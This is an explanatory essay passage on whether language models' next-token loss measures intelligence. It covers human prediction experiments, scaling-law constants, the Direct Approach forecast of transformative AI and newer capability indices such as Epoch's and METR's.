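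Post-training may help explain why these measures did better. If an expert writes "thus" where a post-trained model would nearly always write "so", the model might give "thus" a probability of 0.1%. Its loss would then be about 10 bits, even if "thus" is its second-ranked token. A measure based on token rankings would hardly penalise this difference in style. Patel and colleagues didn't test this explanation, and they caution that the measures they selected don't necessarily show why the method works.

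The winning score is also computed entirely from next-token predictions. The study is therefore evidence only against average loss as a summary of those predictions, which may still contain a great deal of information about ability.

The comparison wasn't quite even. The learned combination used results on other benchmarks, while the loss was a single number. The researchers also tested each ranking on all 18 models, including those they had used to fit the combination. Solutions written by language models might favour candidates related to those models. And if the researchers averaged the web loss per token rather than per character, differences in how the model families split text into tokens would have made that loss less accurate.

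It is also unclear how much of the weak correlation comes from post-training. Studies of base models found far stronger correlations, but they mostly used easier benchmarks. Separating the effect of post-training from that of benchmark difficulty would require measuring the loss of the 18 models' base versions and comparing it with scores on the same six benchmarks.

Patel and colleagues found that their measures were useful before post-training too. They tried to predict which of 25 training corpora would produce the best models with 1 billion parameters. One of their measures, calculated from tiny models, put over 85% of pairs of corpora in the right order. Training the tiny models took about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power needed to train a full-size one. Ranking the corpora equally well by small models' benchmark scores took about 10,000 times as much computing power as using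 the tiny models.

In another experiment, they used the first 80,000 steps of a model's training to predict its accuracy on ten benchmarks after 1.4 million steps. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with their measures and 5.9 with loss, though loss gave the better prediction on three of the ten. All these predictions were for one 7-billion-parameter model. The best measure also varied by use, so developers could not replace loss with the same measure everywhere.

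### Does the base model limit what post-training can achieve?

Someone who still trusts the loss could reply that post-training only brings out abilities the base model already has. On this view, a finished model's loss is a poor guide to its ability because post-training has distorted it, but the base model's loss still limits how good the finished model can become.

There is good reason to think reinforcement learning has some limit, because it can make a correct answer more likely only if the model occasionally produces one. Suppose developers train models A and B from the earlier example with 64 attempts per question. Model A will almost certainly find a correct answer to every question. Model B has about a 1 in 16,000 chance of finding one for its tenth question, so it will usually have no correct answer to learn from on that question.

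Earlier studies cited by Chen and colleagues found that a model's success with repeated attempts strongly predicts how well it will do after reinforcement learning. Han and colleagues' finding that models with lower loss generally do better after fine-tuning also supports the reply.

But models A and B have the same loss, and only one of them is a good candidate for this training. Post-training is limited by the model's chance of producing a correct answer on each question, which the average loss measures poorly. The base model with the lower loss doesn't always make the better finished model, as shown by the exceptions that Han and colleagues found and by the experiment by Wen and colleagues, in which an earlier copy gave better results.

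The limit can also move during training. A model that learns to solve easy problems may then have a reasonable chance of solving slightly harder ones and learning from those. AlphaZero's progress in chess shows that a weak starting point need not limit how good a system becomes when success is easy to check.

OpenAI's models illustrate how much developers have come to rely on other sources of progress. Epoch AI, a research organisation, concluded in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier and generally less capable model. Ranking the two by training compute would therefore probably have put the weaker model first. Ranking them by their base models' losses might have done the same, but OpenAI hasn't published those losses, and better data or training methods could have given GPT-5 the lower loss despite using less compute.

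## If loss tracks intelligence, why do people predict text so badly?

The comparisons so far have all been between language models. People can predict text too, and they are the clearest example of general intelligence. But when researchers tested people against small language models that can't keep a story straight, the models predicted text better. If low loss went with general intelligence in every kind of mind, people should have won easily.

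### Shannon's guessing game

In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon used human guesses to estimate the entropy of English. Speakers of a language know a lot about which letters tend to follow which, even if they couldn't write it down. Shannon had a subject guess a passage one character at a time from the 26 letters and the space, guessing again until right. In a passage of 102 characters, the subject needed one guess for 79 characters and more than five guesses for 8.

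The number of guesses doesn't reveal the probability of each letter, but it limits what the entropy could be. Suppose the first guess is right 80% of the time and the second guess is right the other 20%. Every letter might be an 80–20 gamble, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits per letter. Or 60% of the letters might be certain and the other 40% a coin toss between two letters, which gives 0.4 bits. Shannon proved that the entropy must lie between these two extremes:

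Σ i × (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) × log₂ i ≤ entropy ≤ −Σ qᵢ × log₂ qᵢ

Here qᵢ is the share of letters the subject finds on guess i. With about 100 letters of context, the subject's first guess was right 80% of the time, and the limits were 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. Strictly, the lower limit holds only for a perfect guesser, though Shannon thought it was safe to use.

These limits describe the text rather than the person guessing it. The upper limit is the loss of an imaginary predictor that ranks letters in the order the subject guesses them and assigns a fixed probability to each rank. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects to treating the game as language modelling, because the subject tries to name the right letter, while a language model estimates how likely each letter is.

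Shannon's sample was also tiny. According to Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii (2019), his wife was his only subject, although he also thanked a colleague for help with the experiments. In *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment Using Mechanical Turk*, they repeated the game with 683 people recruited online, who made 172,954 predictions on sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. The lowest upper limit they measured directly was 1.41 bits per character, and extrapolating to unlimited context gave 1.22. They couldn't stop participants from looking up the sentences.

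### Betting on the next letter

Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced guessing with betting. The subject divides some money among the 27 characters, and the share on the correct one pays back 27 times its value. Someone who puts half their money on the right letter ends up with 13.5 times as much, while someone who spreads it evenly breaks even. After n letters, a subject who started with 1 unit of money and now has S has an average loss of:

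loss per letter = (1 − (1/n) × log₂₇ S) × log₂ 27

At a loss of 1.3 bits, the money grows about elevenfold with each letter. Because the bets are probabilities, this loss is the same quantity as a language model's loss, measured per letter instead of per token.

Twelve subjects bet on the biography of Thomas Jefferson that Shannon had used, and their losses ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits per character. Two more bet on a psychology book and got 1.26 and 1.30. Pooling the subjects' bets gives 1.25, according to Debowski (2018). The method is exhausting, and when Ren and colleagues tried it online, most participants gave up before finishing.

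All of these losses are well above the 0.7 bits per character that Gwern estimated for people. By 2019 the best language model had reached 1.08 bits per character, according to Ren and colleagues. This comparison is rough because the texts were different, but people may not have been better than models at predicting text. If so, there was no human lead to attribute to reasoning and common sense.

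### People and models on the same text

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) tested people and models on the same web pages. Some enthusiasts had claimed that people had a perplexity of about 12, compared with 20.5 for GPT-3. The figure for people came from asking them how human various sentences sounded, not from asking them to predict text, and it relied on extending a curve far beyond the models used to fit it.

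In the first experiment, 60 people guessed tokens one at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. They were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, and members of an online group, and they earned $30 an hour. They got 29% of their 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3 got 56% right, and GPT-Neo, with only 125 million parameters, beat every participant. *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, the blog post that first reported the experiment, gives a lower figure of 49% for GPT-3.

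Practice made little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and their accuracy was between 26% and 32%. Unfamiliar tokens may have held people back, since many are fragments of words. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, the gap between people and models narrowed considerably. They couldn't tell whether this was because fragments had confused people or because the filter had removed many rare names, which models predict better than people do.

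The second experiment measured perplexity. Nobody can write down a probability for each of 50,000 tokens, so 54 people compared two tokens at a time and rated, on an 11-level scale, how confident they were that a particular one came next in the text. Enough comparisons would give the probability a person assigns to the true token. With a vocabulary of three words, for example, someone might think the true word is twice as likely as the second and four times as likely as the third. The true word's probability is then 1/(1 + 1/2 + 1/4), or about 57%.

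With a real vocabulary, this would take about 50,000 questions per token. Shlegeris and colleagues therefore asked only about alternatives generated by a small version of GPT-2, and corrected for how likely the model was to generate each one. From 1,640 comparisons, they estimated that people had a higher perplexity than every model tested, including a two-layer model with 14 million parameters.

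The perplexity experiment is much less precise than the accuracy one. It covered only 120 tokens and assumed that all participants had the same probabilities in mind. The method also tends to underestimate loss, which would have made people look better than they were. In a check on two language models, the underestimate was as large as half a bit. However, some participants found the scoring confusing, which would have worsened their results.

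Together, the experiments are a serious problem for anyone who thinks loss measures intelligence in general. People write far more coherently than GPT-2, and they can plan a holiday or learn a new job. Yet a model about the size of the smallest GPT-2 predicted web text better than everyone tested.

Shlegeris and colleagues explain that predicting text is a different task from writing it, because a writer needs only one reasonable way to continue, while a predictor has to allow for all of them. For example, "but", "yet" and "however" may all work at some point in an essay, and a predictor has to know how often people use each. Predicting web pages also requires knowing an enormous number of names and facts, possibly more than a person can remember.

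### Did the tests measure what people can predict?

Some of the human loss probably comes from difficulty estimating probabilities. Suppose someone is right 80% of the time but always says they are 99% sure. Their average loss is about 1.34 bits, compared with 0.72 bits for someone with the same knowledge who says 80%. This difficulty could explain much of the perplexity result but not the accuracy result, because people can name the most likely token without giving a probability.

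Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, raised a more basic objection in the comments on the blog post. He argued that the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see and hear, and that it probably predicts language at least as well as the models of 2022 did. The game doesn't measure this, because those predictions aren't connected to the conscious reasoning and hand movements needed to play it. Cannell compared the test to attaching GPT-3 to a robot with a camera and making it play the same game on a screen without training it to do so. GPT-3 would fail, but that wouldn't show that it can't predict text.

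Cannell suggested estimating the human loss from people's other abilities. Researchers would measure how well people read, write and do mathematics, then work out what loss a language model with the same scores would have. But this assumes that loss tracks ability, which is the question at issue, so capable people would be assigned a low loss however badly they predict text. Another commenter replied that people may be good at mathematics for reasons that have little to do with predicting text.

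People read a word faster when they expect it, so researchers can study people's predictions through reading speed, without asking for them. Oh and Linzen (2026), in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*, review experiments that compare reading times with language models' probabilities. In earlier studies, models with lower loss matched human reading times better. But from about 2022, with more powerful models, further improvements in prediction made the match worse.

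The kinds of words involved suggest that models predict text better partly because they remember more. In Oh and Linzen's example, a model predicts "Tupelo" after "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", but many readers don't know where he was born. Reading times show that people predict proper names much less well than models do, and the gap is wider for larger models. When a passage appears twice in a text, models predict the second copy almost perfectly. People predict it less accurately, and their reading speeds up less than it would if they remembered every word.

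This is indirect evidence against Cannell's view that people have an equally good text predictor hidden in their brains. Reading speed also depends on other things, such as how hard a sentence is to parse, and a poor match between models and readers doesn't measure people's prediction loss. But models seem to do better exactly where their memory gives them an advantage, which fits the results of the guessing experiments.

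People may also predict text badly because they have had hardly any training. The top Go players beaten by DeepMind's program AlphaGo had spent years on the game and were the most talented of a huge number of players, whereas nobody has spent years predicting tokens. Little improvement over five hours of practice doesn't show how much people would improve over five years. Shlegeris and colleagues thought that some people might eventually beat medium-sized models, but that even the best were very unlikely to beat much larger ones.

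If Cannell is right, loss might still track intelligence across all kinds of minds, and researchers haven't measured the human value. If people really are worse predictors, as seems more likely, researchers can't use loss to compare people with models, but they could still use it to compare models with one another. Similarly, cars with more powerful engines usually have higher top speeds, but a lorry can have a more powerful engine than a sports car and still be slower.

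A commenter on the blog post suggested that people may be much better than GPT-3 at the parts of predicting language that matter in everyday life, such as working out what someone is trying to say or what mood they are in. People may also be much worse at parts that hardly matter, such as predicting which of several equivalent phrases someone will use, and the average loss gives a lot of weight to word choice. Similar models trained on similar text learn both kinds of prediction, so their losses are easier to compare.

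### How much text did it take?

People and models also differ enormously in experience, which matters if intelligence is efficiency in acquiring skills, as Chollet holds. His example is chess. Nobody is born knowing how to play, so a person who plays well must have learned, with abilities they could have used to learn many other things. But a program may play well because its designers built in their own knowledge or because it was trained on a vast number of games.

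He concludes that no single task demonstrates intelligence unless the task is to learn a broad range of new skills. Predicting text comes closer to this than chess does, because a new document may introduce a new subject or set of rules, and a model that learns them quickly will have a lower loss on the rest of the document. But a model can also predict most documents well because it was trained on thousands like them.

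A typical English-speaking child has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, according to Oh and Linzen, while Meta's Llama 3 trained on as many as 15 trillion. Children also learn by seeing and touching things, and evolution has given them a head start, but these advantages would have to be enormous to make up for a factor of 150,000.

The loss of a finished model doesn't reveal such differences. Suppose learner A halves its reducible loss whenever it gets ten times as much text, and learner B needs a hundred times as much:

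| Reducible loss (bits per token) | Text learner A needs | Text learner B needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1 million tokens | 1 million tokens |
| 0.8 | 10 million | 100 million |
| 0.4 | 100 million | 10 billion |
| 0.2 | 1 billion | 1 trillion |
| 0.1 | 10 billion | 100 trillion |

If A trains on 10 billion tokens and B on 100 trillion, they end up with the same loss, although A learns far more efficiently. The difference would matter in a new field with only a few hundred pages of text, where a developer couldn't make up for B's inefficiency with more data.

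Comparing losses after the same amount of training text would solve part of this problem. After 100 million tokens, A's reducible loss is 0.4 bits and B's is 0.8. The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition, similarly limits researchers to 100 million words or fewer. Forecasters usually look at the largest models instead, and developers lower those models' loss partly by adding more text.

### Learning bad chess as well as good

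The blog post *Minimizing Loss ≠ Maximizing Intelligence* argues that people are intelligent partly because they ignore so much. A seven-year-old may learn from an addition problem but will ignore a calculus problem instead of trying to memorise the symbols. A language model can't ignore anything in its training text, because every token counts towards its loss.

The post gives the example of a model trained to predict the moves in every recorded chess game. The model would learn good play, but also how amateurs blunder and which openings were popular in the 1960s. The records take up several gigabytes, while Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, fits in 3 or 4 megabytes. The post concludes that at least 99.9% of the information in the records is useless for winning.

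People probably predict text badly because some of the knowledge it requires is of little use to them. Remembering which phrases each kind of writer prefers, for example, would lower a person's loss but rarely help them do anything else. This is also a reason to expect part of any improvement in a model's loss to be useless for other tasks.

The chess comparison exaggerates the problem, though. Stockfish is small partly because it searches through huge numbers of positions during a game, so it doesn't need to store good moves in advance. A language model doesn't have to store every recorded game either, only the patterns that help predict them. Learning bad play also doesn't necessarily prevent good play, since according to the post, a language model may play better when told to imitate the champion Magnus Carlsen.

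The post uses the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that general models must be worse at what people care about. In the post's description of the theorem, improving on one class of problems always means getting worse on others. This is true only when all possible problems count equally. For example, if all 32 strings of five 0s and 1s are equally likely, 0101 is followed by 0 half the time and by 1 half the time. A rule that continues the pattern is then right half the time, and so is a rule that breaks it. The same is true of every other four-digit beginning, so no rule for predicting the last digit can beat any other on average.

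Real problems aren't spread evenly over all possible problems. Patterns that have held for a long time usually continue, so a learner that expects them to continue will do better at chess, algebra and weather prediction alike. In exchange, it will do worse on patternless problems that rarely come up. The theorem therefore doesn't imply that getting better at essays must make a model worse at chess.

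A trade-off can still arise because a network has limited capacity, and whatever it uses for old chess fashions isn't available for strategy. How much this weakens its strategy depends on the size of the network and on how much its skills overlap. We can't work that out from the theorem or from the example of Stockfish, which shows only that a specialised program can be very good at one game.

### A test on unfamiliar games

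The post predicts that newer models trained by predicting their data will keep improving on the usual benchmarks but will barely improve at new games at least as complex as chess. A sufficiently new game is unlike anything in the training text, so a model can't rely on having seen it. If the prediction fails, that could prove the argument wrong.

ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive games from the ARC Prize Foundation, is the closest thing to such a test. People can solve all the games. When the foundation released it in March 2026, the best score for a leading model was 0.50%. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September. The foundation measured Astra's score with its standard harness, the software that connects a model to the games. It uses this harness to compare models from different developers.

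This is a large improvement in six months and seems to count against the prediction, but it isn't a clean test of the prediction or of loss as a proxy. The games are probably much simpler than chess. Developers may also have trained their newer models on similar games once they knew what the benchmark involved, which would make the games less novel to those models.

The harness also greatly affects the score. Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with another that used OpenAI's own features for managing the model's context. Astra's loss on human text was the same in both cases, so it can't explain the difference.

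Most importantly, these models had post-training, which can teach a model useful skills while barely lowering its loss. Their higher scores could therefore come mostly from better post-training.

That possibility would save only part of the post's argument. Its author also claimed that training with human feedback can't overcome the weaknesses of a model that first learned by predicting text, and that systems built this way would keep failing at new and difficult problems. The ARC-AGI-3 results are evidence against that broader pessimism, whichever stage of training was responsible for them. To find out how much lower loss contributed, researchers could give base models with different losses the same post-training and compare their scores on games that none of the developers had seen.

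## Can the loss be used to forecast when AI will match people?

A loss-based forecast of when AI will match people needs a target below a human reader's loss, because small language models passed that level years ago without matching people at much else. Forecasters have tried the entropy of English and, later, the loss at which an expert could no longer tell a model's writing from a person's.

### Drawing a line to the entropy of English

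In *Forecasting progress in language models* (2021), Matthew Barnett estimated when language models' loss would fall to the entropy of English. He plotted the best published losses on several benchmarks against their dates, fitted straight lines, and calculated when each line would reach 0.6 bits per character, Shannon's lower limit for that entropy. The median date was June 2022 and the mean was December 2024, with one benchmark as late as 2034. Using other targets between 0.4 and 0.8 bits moved the dates by a few years at most. Barnett concluded that a human-level language model would probably arrive in the mid-2020s if the trends held.

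He acknowledged several weaknesses. He had not estimated the entropy of each benchmark's own text, and some of the record results came from models with extra training data. A model that reached the entropy would also be better than humans at prediction.

The straight line is a bigger problem because, as Gao noted about scaling trends, the loss has to level off somewhere. Barnett later recognised that he had given this too little attention. If the loss flattens as scaling laws describe, reaching the entropy takes infinite computing power, so "human level" has to lie slightly above it, and Barnett then needed a way to decide how far above.

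Another early estimate, in a reply to *Where is human level on text prediction*, assumed that human-level prediction would take 2.2 million times as much computing power as GPT-3. Developers would reach that level in 2027 if the largest training runs kept doubling in size every 3.4 months, which the writer thought a little unlikely.

### The scaling law

*Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) proposed the Direct Approach, a method for forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. The method converts a model's loss into the length of text over which the model could pass for a human writer. It then estimates how much computing power a model would need to pass for a human writer over a given length, such as that of a scientific paper.

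The method uses a scaling law from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained more than 400 models and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the next-token loss in nats, N is the number of parameters in the model, and D is the number of tokens it trained on. E is the irreducible loss. A/N^α is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and B/D^β is the extra loss from its limited training data. A and B set the scale of these two terms, and the exponents α and β determine how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

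The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so the formula gives:

L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.94 nats per token

The reducible loss is the sum of the last two terms, about 0.25 nats. Halving it takes about 90 times as much computing power, even if the developer divides that power optimally between model size and data.

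### How long could a model pass for a person?

The reducible loss is the KL divergence between human text and the model, which also measures how easily a judge can tell them apart. Barnett and Besiroglu imagine an ideal judge who knows the exact probabilities that human writers and the model each give every token. If human writers would choose a token with a probability of 0.2 and the model with 0.1, that token favors a human author by 2 to 1. The judge combines the evidence from successive tokens until reaching a chosen level of confidence, such as 90%.

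When the text is human, each token provides evidence equal to the reducible loss on average. A judge who starts out undecided needs odds of 9 to 1, or 2.20 nats of evidence, to be 90% confident. The judge will end up on the wrong side a tenth of the time, so the average evidence in the right direction is 0.9 × 2.20 − 0.1 × 2.20, or about 1.76 nats. Therefore:

average number of tokens needed ≈ 1.76 / reducible loss

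For Chinchilla, this is about 7 tokens. If the model wrote the text, the answer depends on the KL divergence in the other direction, which the loss doesn't measure.

No human could judge a text from 7 tokens, so Barnett and Besiroglu divide the evidence from each token by a slowdown factor. With a factor of 50, a human judge would need about 360 tokens of Chinchilla's writing, or a few paragraphs. Nobody has measured this factor, but a poll of Epoch AI's staff produced a median estimate of 53, with a 15th percentile of about 10 and an 85th percentile of 290.

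A proposed experiment would measure the slowdown factor. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person or a model had written it. They would earn more for stopping early and for being right as often as they claimed. Comparing their stopping points with the ideal judge's would give the factor, and repeating the test with other models would show whether it stays constant.

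The last input is the length of text over which the model has to pass as human. In the authors' example, a grandmaster could distinguish a chess program from another grandmaster only after 250 moves. Since most games are shorter than that, the program must play about as well as a grandmaster. For scientific research, Epoch AI's *Direct approach interactive model* starts from an average paper length of about 5,600 tokens. Its default range is wide, from 2,000 to 222,000 tokens, because a paper's length is only a rough guide to how long a model must reason reliably.

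With a slowdown factor of 50 and a target of 5,600 tokens, the reducible loss has to fall to 1.76 × 50 / 5,600, or about 0.016 nats per token, which is about a sixteenth of Chinchilla's.

### Why the answer is an upper bound

The Direct Approach assumes that a model is at least as competent as the people it imitates if nobody can tell its work from theirs, because a flaw would give it away. But a model can match or surpass people and still be easy to tell apart from them. A Go program, for example, can beat every human player with moves that no human would choose. Developers may also find a way to automate science that takes less computing power than imitating scientists word for word. The method therefore estimates how much computing power would be enough, and AI could match people with far less.

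The slowdown factor weakens this argument. In the example above, the ideal judge would identify the model after about 112 tokens, while the human judge would read an entire paper without being sure. The paper would therefore contain many differences from human writing that the human judge missed. Small differences in word choice wouldn't matter, but an expert can also miss a subtle error in a proof, which can make the paper worthless. The method also requires less computing power when the judge is less perceptive, even though the scientific research is no easier.

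### Recalculating with corrected constants

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to reproduce the constants that the Direct Approach depends on. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 245 results from a chart that showed loss as colour, reading each loss to within about 0.01 nats. They excluded five results that the formula fitted badly, all from large models trained on very little text, and fitted the formula to the rest.

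Their constants were E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. Hoffmann and colleagues' fitting program had stopped before finding the best values, as one of them confirmed. Rounding added to the error, because shortening β from 0.2849 to 0.28 changes the data term by about 13% at 100 billion tokens. The new constants also agree better with other evidence. They imply that the best ratio for a model of Chinchilla's size is about 20 training tokens per parameter, which is the ratio Hoffmann and colleagues used. The original constants imply about 70.

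The table applies each version to Chinchilla and to the target of 5,600 tokens with a slowdown factor of 50. Computing power is measured in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations used in training (roughly 6 × N × D).

| Constants | E | Chinchilla's reducible loss | Tokens an ideal judge needs | FLOP to reach the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, as published | 1.69 | 0.25 | 7 | 3 × 10^31 |
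| Original, before rounding | 1.693 | 0.23 | 8 | 2 × 10^31 |
| Refit | 1.817 | 0.16 | 11 | 2 × 10^29 |
| Refit with the five outlying results | 1.89 | 0.12 | 14 | 2 × 10^28 |

The original and refitted formulas give almost the same total loss for Chinchilla, at 1.94 and 1.97 nats. But they divide it differently between reducible and irreducible loss, and the refitted formula lowers the estimate of the computing power needed to reach the target by a factor of more than 100. Including the five outliers lowers it by about another factor of ten.

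The estimated amount of training text changes even more. The published constants give about 50 quadrillion tokens. The refit gives about 700 trillion, which is still nearly 50 times what Llama 3 was trained on. Both calculations assume that developers can find that much new text of the same kind.

### From computing power to a date

Barnett's own central estimate was that training transformative AI would take between 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP with 2022 algorithms, and he considered 10^40 a reasonable hard upper bound. Training Chinchilla took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP. He based his numbers partly on how long a text Chinchilla could write while reasoning coherently. Under his method, someone who thinks it could manage a tweet but not a short blog post would choose a slowdown factor between 10 and 50, then use the scaling law to estimate the compute needed for a text as long as a scientific paper. He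 later put the centre of his estimate at about 10^32 FLOP with 2023 algorithms, give or take a factor of a thousand, in a discussion of *A compute based framework for thinking about the future of AI*.

Barnett called the method very speculative and thought it would most likely prove useless for forecasting transformative AI. He published it because he thought the existing models were probably worse. The best-known one estimated computing needs by comparing AI with human brains and biological evolution, and its estimates spanned more than 20 orders of magnitude. Barnett argued that experiments could at least narrow the uncertainty in his method.

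To turn computing power into a date, a forecaster has to predict how quickly developers will get more of it and how quickly better algorithms will reduce the amount they need. Epoch AI's interactive model combines these predictions with the Direct Approach. Because the Direct Approach gives an upper bound, the model shifts its estimates downward, so that 10^32 FLOP becomes 10^30. Its default settings give a median date of 2029 for transformative AI, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084. Epoch AI stresses that this isn't its staff's overall view. The model's page lists A as 306 instead of 406.4, which would by itself cut the computing power needed for a given loss by more than half.

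The assumptions about growth can matter more than the loss. Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute ran an earlier version of the model with predictions from a forecasting tournament held in 2022:

| Source of the growth assumptions | Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's defaults at the time | 34% to 91% | 2036 |
| Experts | 6% to 20% | 2052 |
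| Superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting | 6% to 11% | 2065 |

The tournament's participants also expected slower progress in algorithms, but the difference in spending had the largest effect. The model gave a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070 with the superforecasters' own assumptions, but they didn't believe this result. Their direct estimate was under 4%, using a strict definition that required a year in which the world economy grows by more than 15%.

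So far, spending has grown much faster than they expected. In AXRP's *Jaime Sevilla on Forecasting AI*, a 2024 podcast interview, Epoch AI's director said that the computing power used to train notable models was growing about fourfold a year, mainly because developers were spending more. Better algorithms were also cutting the computing power needed for a given performance by about two thirds a year. Together, these trends multiply effective computing power by about twelve each year. At that rate, the hundredfold difference between the original and refitted constants shifts the forecast by only about two years. If the combined gain were 1.5-fold a year, the shift would be more than eleven years.

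### Does the irreducible loss belong to the text?

Hoffmann and colleagues write that E should correspond to the entropy of natural text, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes it that way. One of Barnett's readers objected that E is only the lowest loss that a particular kind of model can approach on a particular corpus. Another design could have a different limit.

Barnett replied that the two should be equal if the family of models is broad enough, because one way to define entropy is as the loss that better and better models approach. But he agreed that nobody can be sure real models would reach that limit, partly because a model can read only a limited amount of preceding text.

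Some evidence supports the reader's view. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) fitted the same kind of law to diffusion models, which generate text by repeatedly filling in or refining a passage instead of writing it from left to right. The fitted irreducible loss was higher than for ordinary language models. The entropy of the text doesn't depend on the model, so at least one of the fitted values must be wrong as an estimate of entropy. The comparison isn't entirely fair, however, because the figure reported for a diffusion model is usually an upper limit on its loss.

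If the true entropy is 0.05 nats below E, even an infinitely large model of this kind would keep a reducible loss of 0.05 nats. An ideal judge could identify the model after about 35 tokens, and a human judge with a slowdown factor of 50 could do so after about 1,800, so it would never pass for a scientist over a paper of 5,600 tokens. The Direct Approach would then give no upper bound, however much computing power developers had.

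Small errors in E also matter more as models improve. The table shows how many tokens an ideal judge would need if someone measured a model's total loss on the same corpus and subtracted each estimate of E:

| Measured loss | Tokens needed if E = 1.693 | Tokens needed if E = 1.817 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.50 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 2.00 | 5.7 | 9.6 |
| 1.83 | 13 | 137 |

At a loss of 2.50 the choice hardly matters, but at 1.83 it changes the answer tenfold. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 nats for E, about twice the target reducible loss in the earlier example. Barnett and Besiroglu avoid subtracting E by calculating the reducible loss from the other two terms. But the fit determines those terms together with E, so an error in one leads to errors in the others.

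The shape of the formula is uncertain too. *Skaling* (2026) compared it with a law in which the effects of model size and data interact. On one large set of training runs, the new law's error was about a third as large for bigger models and less than half as large for models trained on more data. It did only slightly better on the most distant predictions, and worse in some other comparisons. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) found that the original advice on how to divide computing power between parameters and data holds up well. But E has no effect on the best division, so that advice can be right even if the estimate of E is wrong.

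### Other objections to the Direct Approach

The same reader pointed out that people predict tokens worse than GPT models do, and asked why a low loss should then indicate human-level reasoning. Barnett answered that the method tests whether people can distinguish two kinds of writing, and never compares a model's predictions with a person's. This seems a good reply, and it means that the human prediction experiments that undermined the earlier forecasts don't undermine the Direct Approach.

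He gave a weaker answer to the objection that scientific papers would have a different loss, and probably a different scaling law, from web text. He had raised this problem himself, and replied only that he had used the best data available.

The reader also argued that an important new paper goes beyond everything in the corpus, so a model might imitate existing papers perfectly and never discover anything. Barnett replied that GPT-3.5 could already write original poems, which suggested that models learn how to produce such writing rather than merely copy it. Poems are weak evidence that models can make discoveries, because a poem doesn't have to be true, and a convincing results section might describe an experiment that nobody carried out.

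In his *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere found the approach elegant but wanted its assumptions to be more explicit. He notes that the scaling law has four adjustable constants besides E, and that forecasters can estimate E only by fitting the others too. He thought most of the uncertainty would come from whether the law continues to hold.

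He also questioned the model of the human judge. People who knew they reacted too slowly to evidence could correct for it, so he suspected they sometimes misread which way the evidence pointed. A judge's confidence also might not rise steadily, because a language model could write almost perfectly for pages and then make one revealing mistake, as image generators did when they drew hands badly.

The calculation also assumes that a long enough sample of language is representative of the whole. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that this isn't strictly true, and Sempere wondered whether new scientific discoveries might be an exception. He still recommended publishing the report as a conditional forecast of an upper limit on the computing power needed.

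### What forecasters track now

The loss can be used more modestly to predict benchmark scores. *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* did this with results from GPT-3's eight model sizes, using a scaling law to extrapolate the loss. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* later found that combined benchmarks were more predictable than single tasks, in line with the studies described earlier.

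Forecasters now mostly follow measures of ability that don't involve the loss. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many benchmarks. It estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's capability, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* gives GPT-4 a score of 125.8 and reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before. GPT-5 scored 150, and in September 2026 GPT-6 Astra reached 167, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

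The index measures finished models, so it includes the effects of post-training, which the loss doesn't measure. But its points have no natural meaning, and no score corresponds to human-level ability. Extending the trend of roughly 14 to 16 points a year gives an estimate of when a model might score 200, but not of what that model could do. The estimate also depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes.

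METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale that is easier to interpret. It times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reported that this time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, and that it had doubled about every 89 days since 2024. METR later corrected an error that had raised recent horizon values by up to a fifth. The UK AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of just over four months for the task length at which models succeed 80% of the time.

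Like the Direct Approach, METR measures a length, but it tests directly whether models can complete tasks of that length, so it needs no scaling law, entropy estimate or slowdown factor. If the horizon kept doubling every four months, it would grow from 16 hours to a working month of 160 hours in a little over a year. That wouldn't mean AI had matched people, because the model would still fail half of such tasks, and most jobs include work that is harder to define and score than METR's tasks.

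METR is also running out of tasks that are long enough. In May 2026 it put the horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that it can't reliably measure anything longer with its current tasks. In June it said its figures for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. So the latest readings can't show whether progress has sped up or slowed down.

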